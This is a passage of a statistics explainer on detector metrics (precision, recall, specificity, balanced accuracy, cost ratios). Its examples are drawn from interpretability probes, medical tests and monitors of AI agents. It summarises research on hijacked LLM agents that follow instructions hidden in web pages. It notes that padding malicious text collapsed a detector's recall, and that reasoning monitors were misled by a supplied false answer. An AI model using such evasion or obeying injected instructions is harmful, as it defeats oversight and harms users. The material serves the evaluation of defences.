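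Later research has tried to predict absorption and to reduce it. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, study families of concepts, such as apple, banana and pear under fruit. Suppose that *k* members of a family are present, that training charges a penalty λ for each active feature, and that α measures how much the members differ from their shared direction. Zhang and colleagues show that using one shared feature is cheaper than using a separate feature for each member when

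λ > α² × *k* / (*k* − 1).

At the boundary, *k*λ (the penalty for separate features) equals λ + *k*α² (the penalty for one feature plus a reconstruction error). With α = 0.5, the boundary is at λ = 0.5 for two members and about 0.31 for five, so the more members are present, the smaller the penalty needed to merge them. In synthetic data, the switch happened within 15% of the predicted value in all 30 settings. Here the general feature replaces the specific ones, whereas the specific feature "short" replaced the general feature "starts with S". In both cases, the replaced feature is off when its concept is present.

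Measuring absorption in a real model requires positives with known labels, and the first letters of words are easy to label. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) describes the current version of the test, in which researchers look for words on which a letter's main features are inactive but a probe still detects the letter. They count a case as absorption if another active feature supplies the direction that the probe reads. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends the test from letters to families of concepts.

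*C²R* (2026) adds a term to SAE training that encourages consistency across samples. At the recommended strength, this cut the absorption score on Gemma 2 2B from 0.199 to 0.059, slightly below the 0.061 of an existing alternative. Doubling the strength lowered the score to 0.043, but the SAE then preserved the model's outputs less well than without the term. Absorption therefore still occurs in the best recent SAEs, but it is a much smaller problem than it was in 2024, at least for first letters.

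Absorption may not be the only cause of low recall. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) uses synthetic concepts to compare the SAE features active for two concepts separately with those active when both are present. The combined input rarely activated unexpected features, so precision stayed near 1. Some expected features failed to activate, which lowered recall, though only mildly in most settings. The paper suggests that SAEs with too few features mix several concepts into each feature, which can push a feature below its threshold when concepts combine.

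### Estimating recall from unflagged units

Synthetic data and first letters have labels for every unit. In most other cases, someone has to check units by hand, and it's natural to check only the ones the detector flagged. In medicine, the resulting error is called verification bias. If only patients with a positive test have a biopsy, nobody discovers the disease in patients who tested negative.

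Suppose a detector flags 100 of 10,000 units, and a team checks all 100 and finds that 90 are positive. Precision is 90%. The 9,900 unchecked units could contain any number of positives, so recall could be anywhere from 0.9% to 100%. If the team calculated recall from the checked units alone, it would always get 100%, because the detector flagged all of those units.

The remedy is to check a random sample of the unflagged units. Say the team draws 500 of the 9,900 and finds five positives, or 1%. It can then estimate that the detector missed about 99 positives in total, which gives

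recall ≈ 90 / (90 + 99) = 48%.

The detector that looked 90% right misses an estimated half or more of the positives it should find. This estimate is rough because it is based on only five units. A 95% Wilson interval, a standard method for proportions based on small counts, puts the share of positives among the unflagged units between 0.43% and 2.32%. That range corresponds to 42 to 230 missed positives and a recall of 28% to 68%.

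| Unflagged units checked | Positives found | Estimated recall | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0 | 100% | 54% to 100% |
| 500 | 5 | 48% | 28% to 68% |
| 2,000 | 20 | 48% | 37% to 58% |

Checking four times as many units only halves the width of the range. Even if the team had found no positives in its 500 units, it couldn't have ruled out a recall as low as 54%, because positives too rare to appear in the sample could still be numerous across 9,900 units. But a range of 28% to 68% is far more informative than 0.9% to 100%, and it is enough to refute a claim that the detector finds nearly everything.

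The team has to sample the unflagged units at random. If it checks only those with the highest scores, it will probably find more missed positives for the same effort, but it cannot scale that count up to all 9,900. Each positive found this way lowers the upper bound on recall, but the lower bound remains unknown.

### A detector checked in both directions

In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) set out to measure how often language models' explanations acknowledge an influence on their answers. He gave four models multiple-choice questions preceded by a sentence saying that a domain expert had chosen a particular wrong option. This raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points in three models and by about 30 in the fourth. He then asked each model to explain its answers and used a text detector with five word patterns to find which of the 8,464 explanations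 attributed the answer to the expert.

He read every flagged explanation. For the smallest model in the main analysis, 35 of the 41 were genuine, a precision of 85%. The other six all came from one group of questions whose subject matter involved a specialist.

Discarding the false alarms was not enough to support the claim the argument starts from, that explanations rarely mention the expert. Confirmed hits give only a lower bound on how often explanations do so, and a detector with poor recall would make mentions look rare even if they were common.

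Eftekharizadeh therefore put the unflagged explanations through three further screens. The first searched for 44 terms that could refer to the expert's opinion, a far wider vocabulary than the detector's five patterns. The second searched for attributions phrased without the detector's nouns. The third searched the remaining explanations for any reference to a person or an act of speaking. He read every candidate and found eight genuine mentions that the detector had missed.

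The published mention rates imply about 211 genuine mentions across the four models. If that total includes the eight misses, the detector's recall was about 96%, and correcting for the misses raises the overall mention rate only from 2.4% to 2.5%. Nobody could have known the correction would be this small before the search.

In seven of the eight cases, the detector failed because the explanation was cut off at its 48-token limit, just before the word for the expert. The detector would have caught these with a longer limit, but not with more patterns. Other explanations might also have mentioned the expert if they had continued, and no screen of the existing text can find those.

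The 96% is best read as an upper limit on recall, because a mention that all three screens missed would still count as a negative. As Eftekharizadeh acknowledges, "a screen can only bound what it did not find". He could check for missed mentions by reading a random sample of the explanations that no screen selected, but if he read 500 and found none, the 95% confidence limit would still allow for around 60 among the rest. When positives are this rare, targeted screens find far more of them per hour of reading than a random sample does, and it makes sense to use both.

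### The price of high recall

A detector can get perfect recall by flagging everything, because the formula for recall doesn't include false alarms. In the example with 100 positives among 10,000 units, this would find all 100, at a precision of 1%. Similarly, an SAE feature that is active on every token has 100% recall for any concept.

Flagging units at random gives a recall equal, on average, to the share of units flagged, so dividing a detector's recall by that share shows how much better it does than chance. The example detector from the first section has a recall of 90% and flags 5.85% of units, which gives a ratio of 90 / 5.85 = 15.4, equal to its lift. The ratio for the attention-head detector of Li and colleagues is only about 1.1, because its recall is 85% and picking the same number of models at random would find 75% of the positives on average.

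Combining detectors is a less crude way to raise recall, and it can do so with little loss of precision. *Ensembles-based Feature Guided Analysis* (2026), which uses rules about neuron activations to detect visual features in images, gives an example with 4,000 positives and 3,203 negatives. One rule flags 2,900 of the positives and 31 negatives, for a precision of 98.9% but a recall of only 72.5%. Another rule flags the other 1,100 positives and 221 negatives. No image can satisfy both rules, because they set opposite conditions on the same neuron. Flagging every image that satisfies either rule raises recall to 100% and lowers precision only to 94.1%.

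The trade-off is much worse when the detectors find the same positives. *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which looks for human-defined concepts in a game-playing agent, points out that a group of SAE features can have lower precision than any of its members, because the members share their true positives but each adds its own false ones. Suppose ten features all flag the same 90 positives, and each also flags ten negatives that no other feature flags. Each feature has a precision of 90%. The group flags 90 positives and 100 negatives, so its precision is 47%, while its recall is the same as a single feature's.

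## Specificity and the choice of negative cases

The group of ten features makes 90 correct flags and 100 false alarms. In a dataset with 9,900 negatives, its specificity (the share of negatives left unflagged) is 99%, even though more than half of its flags are wrong.

The next table shows how high specificity has to be for a detector that finds 90 of 100 positives.

| Specificity | False positives among 9,900 negatives | Precision |
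|---|---|---|
| 95% | 495 | 15.4% |
| 99% | 99 | 47.6% |
| 99.9% | about 10 | 90% |
| 99.99% | about 1 | 99% |

Comparing the false positive rate with the base rate gives a quick check on precision. If the two are about equal, at most about half of the flags can be right, even if the detector finds every positive. In the GPT-2 Small task with the years, 262 edges belong to the reference circuit and 32,661 do not. A method with perfect recall and 99% specificity would return all 262 edges along with about 327 that don't belong.

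Specificity also doesn't measure how a detector performs on positives. A dead SAE feature has a specificity of 100% because it never flags anything. But researchers can measure specificity without any positives. A team that wants to detect a state it has almost never observed can still run its detector on thousands of ordinary inputs and count the flags.

### When the error rates depend on the base rate

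People often prefer recall and specificity to precision because both are supposed to stay the same when the base rate changes. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* tells readers to treat them as "inherently stable", and mentions only in parentheses that they can vary with prevalence in practice. *How to Ease the Pain of Taking a Diagnostic Point of Care Test to the Market* makes the same claim, but only when the settings, study populations and reference standards are similar.

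This condition matters a great deal. Suppose the negatives come in several kinds, and a detector flags some kinds more often than others. If *w*₁ is the share of negatives that are of kind 1, and FPR₁ is the false positive rate on that kind, then

FPR = *w*₁ × FPR₁ + *w*₂ × FPR₂ + …

The base rate π does not appear in this formula, so changing π does not change the overall false positive rate if the shares and the separate rates stay the same. Recall follows the same formula, with kinds of positives in place of kinds of negatives. But in practice, the base rate usually changes because the units come from a different source, and then the shares will probably change too.

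A hypothetical probe flags requests for help with cyber attacks. Of the negatives, 90% are ordinary prompts, and the probe flags 2% of these. The other 10% are legitimate questions about computer security, and it flags 32% of these. The overall false positive rate is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 32% = 5%, the same as for the example detector. At a base rate of 1% and a recall of 90%, precision is again 15.4%.

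Suppose a company installs this probe in a product for security engineers, where half of the negatives are legitimate security questions. The false positive rate rises to 17% and precision falls to 5.1%, even if the base rate is still 1%. In a product where only attackers ask about security, the false positive rate would be 2% and precision would be 31%.

Machine-learning researchers have argued about how often this problem arises. Webb and Ting (2005), in *On the Application of ROC Analysis to Predict Classification Performance*, warned against using error rates from one dataset to predict performance at a different base rate if the classes contain relevant subclasses whose frequencies can change at different rates. Fawcett and Flach (2005), in *A Response to Webb and Ting's On the Application of ROC Analysis*, replied that the concern applies mainly to one of two general types of problem,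 and that there are real problems of the other type where the error rates should hold. Both can be right, because a researcher who randomly discards half of the positives from a test set can safely reuse the old error rates, but one who moves a probe from a benchmark to live traffic cannot assume they still apply.

### Spectrum bias in medicine

Medical tests have the same problem. Ransohoff and Feinstein (1978), in *Problems of Spectrum and Bias in Evaluating the Efficacy of Diagnostic Tests*, warned that a study can overstate how well a test rules a disease in or out unless it includes a broad enough range of patients with and without the disease. They thought that more care on this point, and on keeping the diagnosis independent of the test result, might have prevented the early optimism and later disappointment over two tests. One measured carcinoembryonic antigen, a protein linked to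 some cancers, and the other used the dye nitro-blue tetrazolium to look for signs of bacterial infection.

The usual name for the problem is spectrum bias. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, prefer "spectrum effect", because tests normally perform differently in different groups. They explain the effect with a simulation in which each person has a true value of some trait, such as fasting glucose, and has the disease if that value is at least 7. The test measures the trait with some error. People far from 7 almost always get the right result, so most mistakes involve people close to 7, and the error rates depend on how many such people there are.

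In two simulated populations, 20% of people have the disease. In the first, the trait follows a single bell curve, and the test has a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 95%. In the second, most people are well above or well below 7, and the test has a sensitivity of 98% and a specificity of 99%. The false positive rate is five times as high in the first population, which has more borderline cases.

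Usher-Smith and colleagues also give a hypothetical example of how this could mislead a family doctor considering a new test for bacterial infection. One report compares 40 infected patients from an ear, nose and throat clinic with 60 controls from an orthopaedic clinic, and finds that sensitivity and specificity are both 97%. If 10% of the doctor's patients with colds and sore throats have a bacterial infection, these figures imply a precision of 78%. Another report tests the general population and finds a sensitivity of 72% and a specificity of 92%, which imply a precision of 50%. Adjusting precision for the base rate corrects only part of the first report's error, because the report measured its error rates on the wrong patients. Orthopaedic patients do not represent people who have a sore throat without a bacterial infection.

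*Critical appraisal of studies of diagnostic test accuracy*, a chapter from the University of California, San Francisco, warns that studies which sample sick and healthy people separately tend to include subjects whose status is unusually clear. Interpretability researchers take the same risk when they test a probe on deceptive prompts and plainly honest prompts that they wrote as separate sets.

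The effect also appears in real medical data. Usher-Smith and colleagues cite a review of 23 meta-analyses, about a third of which showed a statistically significant association between prevalence and sensitivity or specificity. On average, specificity fell by 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points for each percentage-point rise in prevalence. A plausible reason is that places with many sick patients also have many patients without the disease who resemble them.

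If the shift always went in the same direction, researchers could perhaps correct for it. Vijfschagt, Burger and colleagues (2025) looked for such a pattern in *Variation in sensitivity and specificity of diverse diagnostic tests across health-care settings*, comparing the accuracy of 13 tests in patients before and after referral to a specialist. All seven signs and symptoms had a higher sensitivity before referral, by 3 to 30 percentage points, contrary to the standard expectation that sensitivity rises after referral, because the disease is more pronounced, and specificity falls. The estimates were imprecise, and most of the confidence intervals overlapped. A rapid influenza test was also more sensitive before referral, by 21 points, while a stool test for bowel disease was 7 or 11 points less sensitive, depending on the threshold. Vijfschagt and colleagues found no pattern that held for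 all tests. Researchers therefore cannot predict the new error rates from the new base rate alone and have to measure them again.

### Easy negatives

An easy negative is one that almost any detector would leave unflagged. Adding easy negatives to a test set raises specificity without improving the detector.

*Corporate-Family Resolution Is Not a String-Matching Problem* (2026) gives a clear example. It tested five methods for deciding whether two company names belong to the same corporate family, using pairs of unrelated companies. All five had a false positive rate of 0.0% on random pairs, but the rates ranged from 1.0% to 6.5% when the two names shared a distinctive word. The random pairs therefore could not show which method was best. They were also unrealistic, because in practice a filter that takes little compute discards most such pairs before matching begins.

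The parentheses experiment of Li and colleagues includes many easy negatives. Its 270 models are divided equally among those with one, two and three layers. None of the 90 one-layer models has a hierarchical attention head, the sign used to predict that a model will follow the nesting rule, and none learned the rule. The detector classifies these 90 models correctly, but counting layers would do so too.

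Li and colleagues report how closely each of these models follows the nesting rule, but not precision or recall, so the counts in the next table are invented. In this example, 120 of the 180 deeper models follow the rule, and the detector flags 90 of those and 20 of the 60 that don't.

| | Two- and three-layer models | All 270 models |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 90 | 90 |
| False negatives | 30 | 30 |
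| False positives | 20 | 20 |
| True negatives | 40 | 130 |
| Specificity | 67% | 87% |
| Precision | 82% | 82% |
| Recall | 75% | 75% |
| Base rate | 67% | 44% |
| Lift | 1.2 | 1.8 |

Pooling the one-layer models with the others raises specificity by 20 percentage points, although the detector makes the same 50 mistakes. Precision and recall stay the same because neither formula includes true negatives. Precision therefore has the advantage that adding negatives the detector would never flag cannot inflate it. Adding them does inflate lift, because it lowers the base rate.

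Li and colleagues avoid this problem by restricting their main comparison to models with two or three layers and by also breaking the results down by depth and by weight decay, a training setting that penalises large weights. In every group of deeper models whose results fell on both sides of 50%, at least three quarters of the models with a hierarchical head followed the nesting rule at least as closely as the median model without one. The heads therefore provide information that depth and weight decay do not. Every two-layer model with the strongest weight decay learned the nesting rule, so that group has no negatives and its specificity is undefined.

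Even the one-layer models are easy negatives only if the label is sensible. About a dozen of them follow neither rule on the new strings and base their answer on the first symbol alone, which happens to match the nesting rule's answer about 55% of the time. A label that requires agreement on more than half of the strings would make these models positives, and the detector would miss all of them. In the invented example, 12 such models would reduce recall from 75% to 68%.

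Which models count as negatives also depends on what the detector is supposed to find. Among models with hierarchical heads, 81% have only the type that Li and colleagues call sign-matching. These heads favour positions on the same side of the nesting boundary as the end of the string, and they accompany the nesting rule without implementing it. Flattening one head at a time, instead of all of them, gave the same result with a weaker effect.

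A detector that flags sign-matching heads can help identify models that follow the nesting rule. But if its target is the heads that carry out the rule, many of the same flags are false positives. We therefore can't infer the detector's specificity for one target from its specificity for the other.

### Hard negatives

A hard negative is a negative case that closely resembles a positive one. The term is common in research on training search systems. *Beyond Topical Similarity* (2026) describes a typical hard negative as a passage that shares words with a question but doesn't answer it. A test set can include hard negatives for the same reason a training set does, to show whether a system has learned the distinction that matters.

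The best demonstration of how negative cases affect precision comes from detectors of hijacked AI agents. An agent is a language model that carries out tasks by using tools such as email and web browsers. An attacker can hide instructions in a web page or message that the agent reads, and the agent may then follow them. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) tested several detectors that judge from the record of a finished session whether the agent followed such instructions.

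These detectors detect behaviour rather than mechanisms inside the model, because none of them uses the agent's activations. Some use only the tools the agent called, their order, and simple features such as session length. Others use the full text of each step, or a numerical summary of it from a separate language model. The formulas for specificity and precision would be the same for a probe on activations, but the probe might misclassify different sessions.

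One detector, a logistic regression, combines counts of each tool's use with ten features of the agent's behaviour. It has an AUROC of 0.879, so a random hijacked session gets a higher score than a random negative about 88% of the time. Abbasi and colleagues set its threshold to flag 80% of the hijacked sessions in the training data, then tested the detector on 831 hijacked sessions and 825 negatives from AgentDrift, a benchmark of synthetic sessions. Its recall was 77.1% and its false positive rate was 19.2%.

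With almost equal numbers of positives and negatives, these rates give a precision of about 80%. But if only 2% of sessions were hijacked, precision would be 7.6%, with 12.2 false alerts for every true one. Other researchers' evaluations rarely address this. Abbasi and colleagues audited eleven evaluations. Attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test sets that contained both classes, and no evaluation varied that share.

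The 825 negatives consist of 600 benign sessions and 225 hard negatives. The detector flags 11.8% of the benign sessions and 38.7% of the hard negatives, so its precision depends heavily on the proportion of hard negatives, even when recall and the base rate are fixed.

| Negatives | Specificity | Precision if 2% of sessions are hijacked |
|---|---|---|
| Benign sessions only | 88.2% | 11.7% |
| 73% benign, 27% hard | 80.8% | 7.6% |
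| Hard negatives only | 61.3% | 3.9% |

The false positive rate is 3.3 times as high when the negatives are all hard negatives as when they are all benign sessions. By the odds formula, this reduces precision as much as lowering the base rate from 2% to about 0.6%. A second regression that ignores tool names and a neural network that reads the sequence of tools also flagged hard negatives more often than benign sessions.

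Abbasi and colleagues conclude that precision means little unless its author states which negatives were used to measure it, and they recommend reporting a false positive rate for each kind of negative. Readers can then calculate the overall rate for the mix they expect. If hard cases make up 10% of a company's ordinary sessions, the overall false positive rate is 0.9 × 11.8% + 0.1 × 38.7% = 14.5%, and precision is 9.8% at the same 2% attack rate.

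The choice of benchmark greatly affects the results for AlignmentCheck, a released monitor that uses a language model to judge, from the user's request and the agent's actions, whether the latest action pursues a goal that the user didn't set. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the language model, recall was nearly the same on two benchmarks, at 87.4% of hijacked sessions on AgentDrift and 88.3% on AgentDojo, for which Abbasi and colleagues used recorded agent runs. But the monitor flagged 31.3% of the negatives on AgentDrift and only 3.8% of the benign runs on AgentDojo. At a 2% attack rate, precision would be 5.4% with the AgentDrift error rates and 32% with the AgentDojo ones. The 32% figure is rough, with a 95% interval from 20% to 59%, but even the lower end is well above 5.4%.

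A case can be hard for one detector and easy for another. A detector that reads the full text of each session flagged none of the 825 negatives on AgentDrift, including the 225 hard ones, while finding 76.3% of the hijacked sessions. But it had learned to recognize the templates used to write the benchmark, which differ for each category of session. The text "2026", for example, appears in 74% of the benign training sessions but only 5% of the hijacked ones. On AgentDojo, the same detector at the same threshold flagged nothing, so its specificity was still 100% but its recall was zero. Abbasi and colleagues suggest that benchmark designers write hard negatives with the same templates as the attacks, which would remove this shortcut.

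Negatives can also be too hard. *Beyond Topical Similarity* notes that the unlabelled passages a search system ranks highest may be relevant. Similarly, if a team collects hard negatives by taking the prompts labelled honest that a deception probe scores highest, some of them may be deceptive. Checking them by hand would show whether the probe or the label is wrong.

In the hijacking study, the regression flagged 21.8% of sessions in which someone tried and failed to hijack the agent. These flags are false positives if the target is a successful hijack, but a security team might be glad to see them. Abbasi and colleagues score these sessions separately, so readers can decide whether to count the flags as errors.

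Reweighting the false positive rates for each kind of negative can predict a detector's specificity on a new mix only if those rates stay the same. When Abbasi and colleagues hid all the tool names from the regression at test time, to imitate an agent with unfamiliar tools, its false positive rate on the same negatives rose from 19.2% to 65.7%, and the neural network's rose from 4.5% to 73.7%. A team using a detector in a new setting has to test it on a sample of negatives from that setting before trusting its specificity.

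Recall can change just as sharply when the positives change, and in security an attacker can choose them. Abbasi and colleagues added 1,200 characters of padding to the malicious text in each hijacked session, and the regression's recall fell from 77.1% to 3.3%. They tested only the detector's scores, so the padded attacks might not have worked on an agent.

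## Balanced accuracy and the cost of each kind of error

A detector can reach 100% recall by flagging everything and 100% specificity by flagging nothing, so researchers often average the two:

balanced accuracy = (recall + specificity) / 2.

The example detector has a recall of 90% and a specificity of 95%, so its balanced accuracy is 92.5%. If those two rates stay the same, balanced accuracy doesn't change with the base rate, but precision falls from 94.7% to 1.8% as the base rate falls from 50% to 0.1%.

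### Three equivalent definitions

Balanced accuracy is the accuracy a detector would have if half of the units were positive. Accuracy weights recall by the base rate π and specificity by 1 − π, so both weights are one half when π is 50%. Guesné, Hanser and colleagues (2024) illustrate this in *Mind your prevalence!* with a classifier that has 71% recall and 89% specificity. As the base rate rises from 0% to 100%, its accuracy falls linearly from 89% to 71%, and at a base rate of 50% it equals the balanced accuracy of 80%.

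Balanced accuracy is also a rescaled version of an older measure, Youden's J, which Youden proposed in 1950 for diagnostic tests:

J = recall + specificity − 1 = TPR − FPR, and balanced accuracy = (J + 1) / 2.

J is 0 for a test with no diagnostic value and 1 for a perfect one. In *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is more reliable than balanced accuracy*, Chicco, Tötsch and Jurman (2021) explain J with three students who take a yes-or-no exam, copy 25%, 50% and 75% of the correct answers respectively, and guess the rest. Their J values are 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, regardless of how many of the correct answers are "yes" or how often the students guess "yes". The example detector has a J of 0.85, so its error rates match those of a procedure that is given the correct labels for 85% of the units and labels the rest at random.

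AUROC is the probability that a random positive scores higher than a random negative, with ties counting half. For a detector that returns only a yes or a no, it equals balanced accuracy. The example detector flags the positive but not the negative in 0.90 × 0.95 = 85.5% of pairs. It flags both or neither in (0.90 × 0.05) + (0.10 × 0.95) = 14% of pairs, which are ties and add 7%. Its AUROC is therefore 85.5% + 7% = 92.5%. For a detector with graded scores, AUROC usually differs from balanced accuracy.

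### The 50% floor

A detector that flags a share *q* of the units at random has an expected recall of *q* and an expected specificity of 1 − *q*, so its expected balanced accuracy is 50% whatever *q* is. Flagging everything or nothing also gives 50%. Balanced accuracy is therefore good for identifying uninformative detectors that score well on other measures. For example, a detector that flags nothing has an accuracy of 99% when 1% of units are positive, and one that flags everything has a precision of 90% when 90% are positive.

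Balanced accuracy also distinguishes the broad and narrow detectors, which both had 50% precision. The broad one finds 90 of the 100 positives and has a balanced accuracy of 94.5%, while the narrow one finds only one positive and has a balanced accuracy of 50.5%.

Balanced accuracy reverses the precision ranking of the Pythia models that Biderman and colleagues used to forecast memorization. Pythia-70M had the highest precision, but it missed four fifths of the memorized sequences, so its balanced accuracy is only about 60%. The model with the lowest precision, Pythia-6.9B, has a balanced accuracy of about 90%.

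### Ranking monitors of written reasoning

Language models often write out their reasoning before they answer, and a second model can monitor that text for faults. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) tested how well eight models do this. The monitors read only the written reasoning, not activations, but the scoring works the same way.

Three language models produced 237 step-by-step solutions to 79 hard physics questions. One of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was also one of the monitors. According to the reference labels, which combine the judgements of physicists and language models, 107 solutions contain a false step and 130 do not. Yeadon and colleagues chose balanced accuracy as their main measure of detection because it gives equal weight to catching errors and avoiding false alarms, and because a monitor can maximize recall by flagging everything or specificity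 by flagging nothing.

The next table gives results for five of the monitors when they did not have the correct answer to the question. Precision is calculated from the published error rates and the 45% base rate.

| Monitor | Recall | Specificity | Balanced accuracy | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 97.2% | 7.8% | 52.5% | 46% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 34.3% | 73.6% | 54.0% | 52% |
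| Kimi K3 | 38.9% | 89.9% | 64.4% | 76% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.9% | 82.2% | 79.5% | 78% |
| Fable 5 | 72.6% | 96.1% | 84.4% | 94% |

DeepSeek V4 Flash would rank first by recall, but only because it flags 94.5% of all solutions. Its balanced accuracy is barely above chance. Precision alone is also inadequate, because Gemini 3.1 Pro finds about twice as many of the faulty solutions as Kimi K3 with almost the same precision.

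The experiment also shows how balanced accuracy can mislead. When the monitors received the correct answer, their mean balanced accuracy rose from 63.7% to 79.6%. This gain doesn't by itself show that they checked reasoning better, because a rule that ignores the reasoning and flags every solution with a wrong final answer would score 88.8%, higher than any of the eight monitors scored without the answer. The rule has a specificity of 100% and catches the 83 faulty solutions that end in a wrong answer. It misses all 24 that reach the correct answer through faulty reasoning, which are the cases a monitor of reasoning most needs to catch.

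Yeadon and colleagues therefore measured recall separately for the two groups. Knowing the answer raised mean recall by 29.9 percentage points on solutions with a wrong answer. On the other 24, it changed recall by −8.3 points (95% interval −19.6 to +3.0). Among solutions with a correct answer, balanced accuracy rose only from 58.6% to 59.7%.

They then gave seven of the monitors a false "correct" answer that matched the wrong answer in the solution. The monitors flagged these solutions 65.9 percentage points less often than when given the true answer, even though the reasoning was identical. Most of the gain in balanced accuracy therefore seems to come from comparing the solution's answer with the supplied one. Balanced accuracy depends on the mix of positives just as recall does, and a high value can come entirely from positives that are easier to detect.

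### Balanced accuracy when positives are rare

About 45% of the physics solutions were faulty, so balanced accuracy and plain accuracy give similar results there. The two diverge when positives are rare, and balanced accuracy is then a poor guide to what fraction of flags are correct. A detector with 95% recall and 95% specificity has a balanced accuracy of 95%, but at a base rate of 0.1% its precision is 1.9%.

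Balanced accuracy can also rise by about the same amount for improvements that affect precision very differently. Raising this detector's specificity to 99.9% or its recall to 100% would bring balanced accuracy to about 97.5%, but the first change would raise precision to 49% while the second would leave it at about 2%.

Jaspers, Caetano and colleagues (2026) also caution, in *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting*, that balanced accuracy may overestimate clinical usefulness when few medical images are positive. They report on RARE25, a competition in which 11 teams built detectors of early neoplasia (abnormal growth that can become cancer) in patients with Barrett's esophagus, a change in the lining of the food pipe.

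The competition ranked teams by their precision at 90% recall. On the full test set, where 12% of the images showed neoplasia, the winner's precision was 32%. Jaspers and colleagues also resampled the images to 100 negatives for each positive, a ratio they consider realistic for routine surveillance. The winner's precision then fell to 3.5%, or about 28 false alarms for each real finding. By the odds formula, a precision of 32% on the full set implies a false positive rate of about 27% and so a balanced accuracy of about 82%, which would be the same at both ratios.

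### The costs implied by balanced accuracy

Researchers also choose the threshold that maximizes balanced accuracy. This requires a strong assumption about how serious the two kinds of error are relative to each other, even though giving recall and specificity equal weight looks neutral.

Let C_miss be the cost of missing a positive and C_false the cost of a false alarm. A detector misses a positive with probability π × (1 − TPR) and raises a false alarm with probability (1 − π) × FPR, so

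expected cost per unit = C_miss × π × (1 − TPR) + C_false × (1 − π) × FPR.

Dividing by C_miss × π doesn't change which threshold is cheapest, and leaves

1 − TPR + *k* × FPR, where *k* = (C_false / C_miss) × (1 − π) / π.

The cheapest threshold is therefore the one that maximizes TPR − *k* × FPR. This is the same as maximizing J, and so balanced accuracy, if *k* = 1, which means that

C_miss / C_false = (1 − π) / π.

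Balanced accuracy weights a miss and a false alarm equally when the base rate is 50%. At a base rate of 1%, it weights a miss 99 times as heavily as a false alarm, and at 0.1%, 999 times as heavily. If the relative importance of the two errors differs from this ratio, the threshold with the highest balanced accuracy may not be the best one.

In *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio*, Smits (2010) makes this objection to using J to choose thresholds for medical tests. He gives the implied cost ratio as one minus the prevalence, which agrees with the formula above if the ratio is the cost of a miss divided by the sum of the two costs. He doubts that this ratio reflects what the decision maker wants. He also points out that the same threshold implies a different ratio in a population with a different prevalence.

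*New patient-oriented summary measure of net total gain in certainty* cites the view that J is a suitable summary when false positives and false negatives have similar costs. If this means the cost of each individual error, it holds only when the base rate is near 50%. At lower base rates, J is suitable when missing every positive would cost about as much as flagging every negative.

An example shows how much the choice of costs matters. Suppose 100 of 10,000 units are positive, and the example detector has four possible thresholds and currently uses the second. The last four columns give the total cost of the errors when a false alarm costs 1 and a miss costs a different amount in each column.

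| Threshold | Recall | FPR | Balanced accuracy | Misses | False alarms | Miss costs 1 | Miss costs 10 | Miss costs 99 | Miss costs 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 97% | 15% | 91.0% | 3 | 1,485 | 1,488 | 1,515 | 1,782 | **4,485** |
| Current | 90% | 5% | 92.5% | 10 | 495 | 505 | 595 | **1,485** | 10,495 |
| Higher | 73% | 1% | 86.0% | 27 | 99 | 126 | **369** | 2,772 | 27,099 |
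| Highest | 43% | 0.1% | 71.5% | 57 | 10 | **67** | 580 | 5,653 | 57,010 |

Each of the four thresholds has the lowest total cost at one of the four cost ratios. If a miss costs 10 times as much as a false alarm, the threshold with the highest balanced accuracy has a total cost 61% above the lowest. Because there are only four thresholds to choose from, the current one has the lowest total cost at any ratio between about 23 and 141, not just at 99. Moving from the third threshold to the current one finds 17 more positives but adds 396 false alarms, which lowers the total cost if a miss costs more than about 23 times as much as a false alarm. Moving on to the lowest threshold finds seven more positives but adds 990 false alarms, which lowers the total cost only if the ratio is above about 141.

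### Stating the weights openly

Kramár and colleagues give a weight of 5 to their Gemini probes' miss rate on attacks, 2 to the false positive rate on hard negatives, and 50 to the false positive rate on benign prompts unrelated to cyber attacks. They want to almost never flag these unrelated prompts, but find it acceptable to flag a hard negative occasionally.

A weight of 50 against 5 may seem to imply that a false alarm is ten times as bad as a miss. But the weights apply to error rates, not to individual errors, so converting them into costs requires the base rate. For attacks and unrelated prompts,

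C_miss / C_false = (5 / 50) × (1 − π) / π.

If one prompt in 1,000 were an attack, a missed attack would count as much as about 100 false alarms, but maximizing balanced accuracy would make it count as much as 999 false alarms.

An earlier version of the work gave misses a weight of 1 instead of 5. Kramár and colleagues raised the weight because the miss rates were extremely high, and they publish both sets of results. The next table shows both for the probe they selected for further tests. They used the weights to choose both the threshold and which of 100 training runs to keep, so the two rows may come from different runs of the same design.

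| Weight on misses | Flagged unrelated prompts | Flagged hard negatives | Missed short attacks | Missed long attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.7% | 6.7% | 8.6% | 3.0% |
| 1 | 0.2% | 2.0% | 16.7% | 10.0% |

With the lower weight, the probe misses about twice as many short attacks and flags about a third as many unrelated prompts. If one prompt in 1,000 were a short attack and the rest were unrelated, precision would be about 12% with the higher weight and 28% with the lower one.

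The weights also affect which method looks best. Gemini 2.5 Flash, when prompted to classify the requests, returns a verdict and has no threshold to adjust, so its error rates were identical in both comparisons. It had the lowest weighted error of all the methods when misses had a weight of 5, but seven others matched or beat it when misses had a weight of 1. The paper gives the error rate on each dataset, so readers who disagree with the weights can calculate their own ranking.

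### F1 and the Matthews correlation coefficient

Two other common measures also combine the four counts into a single number. F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, can be written as

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN).

True negatives don't appear in this formula, so F1, like precision, doesn't depend on how many negatives the detector correctly leaves unflagged. F1 also has no fixed value for chance performance. Flagging everything gives an F1 of 0.95 when 90% of the units are positive and 0.02 when 1% are.

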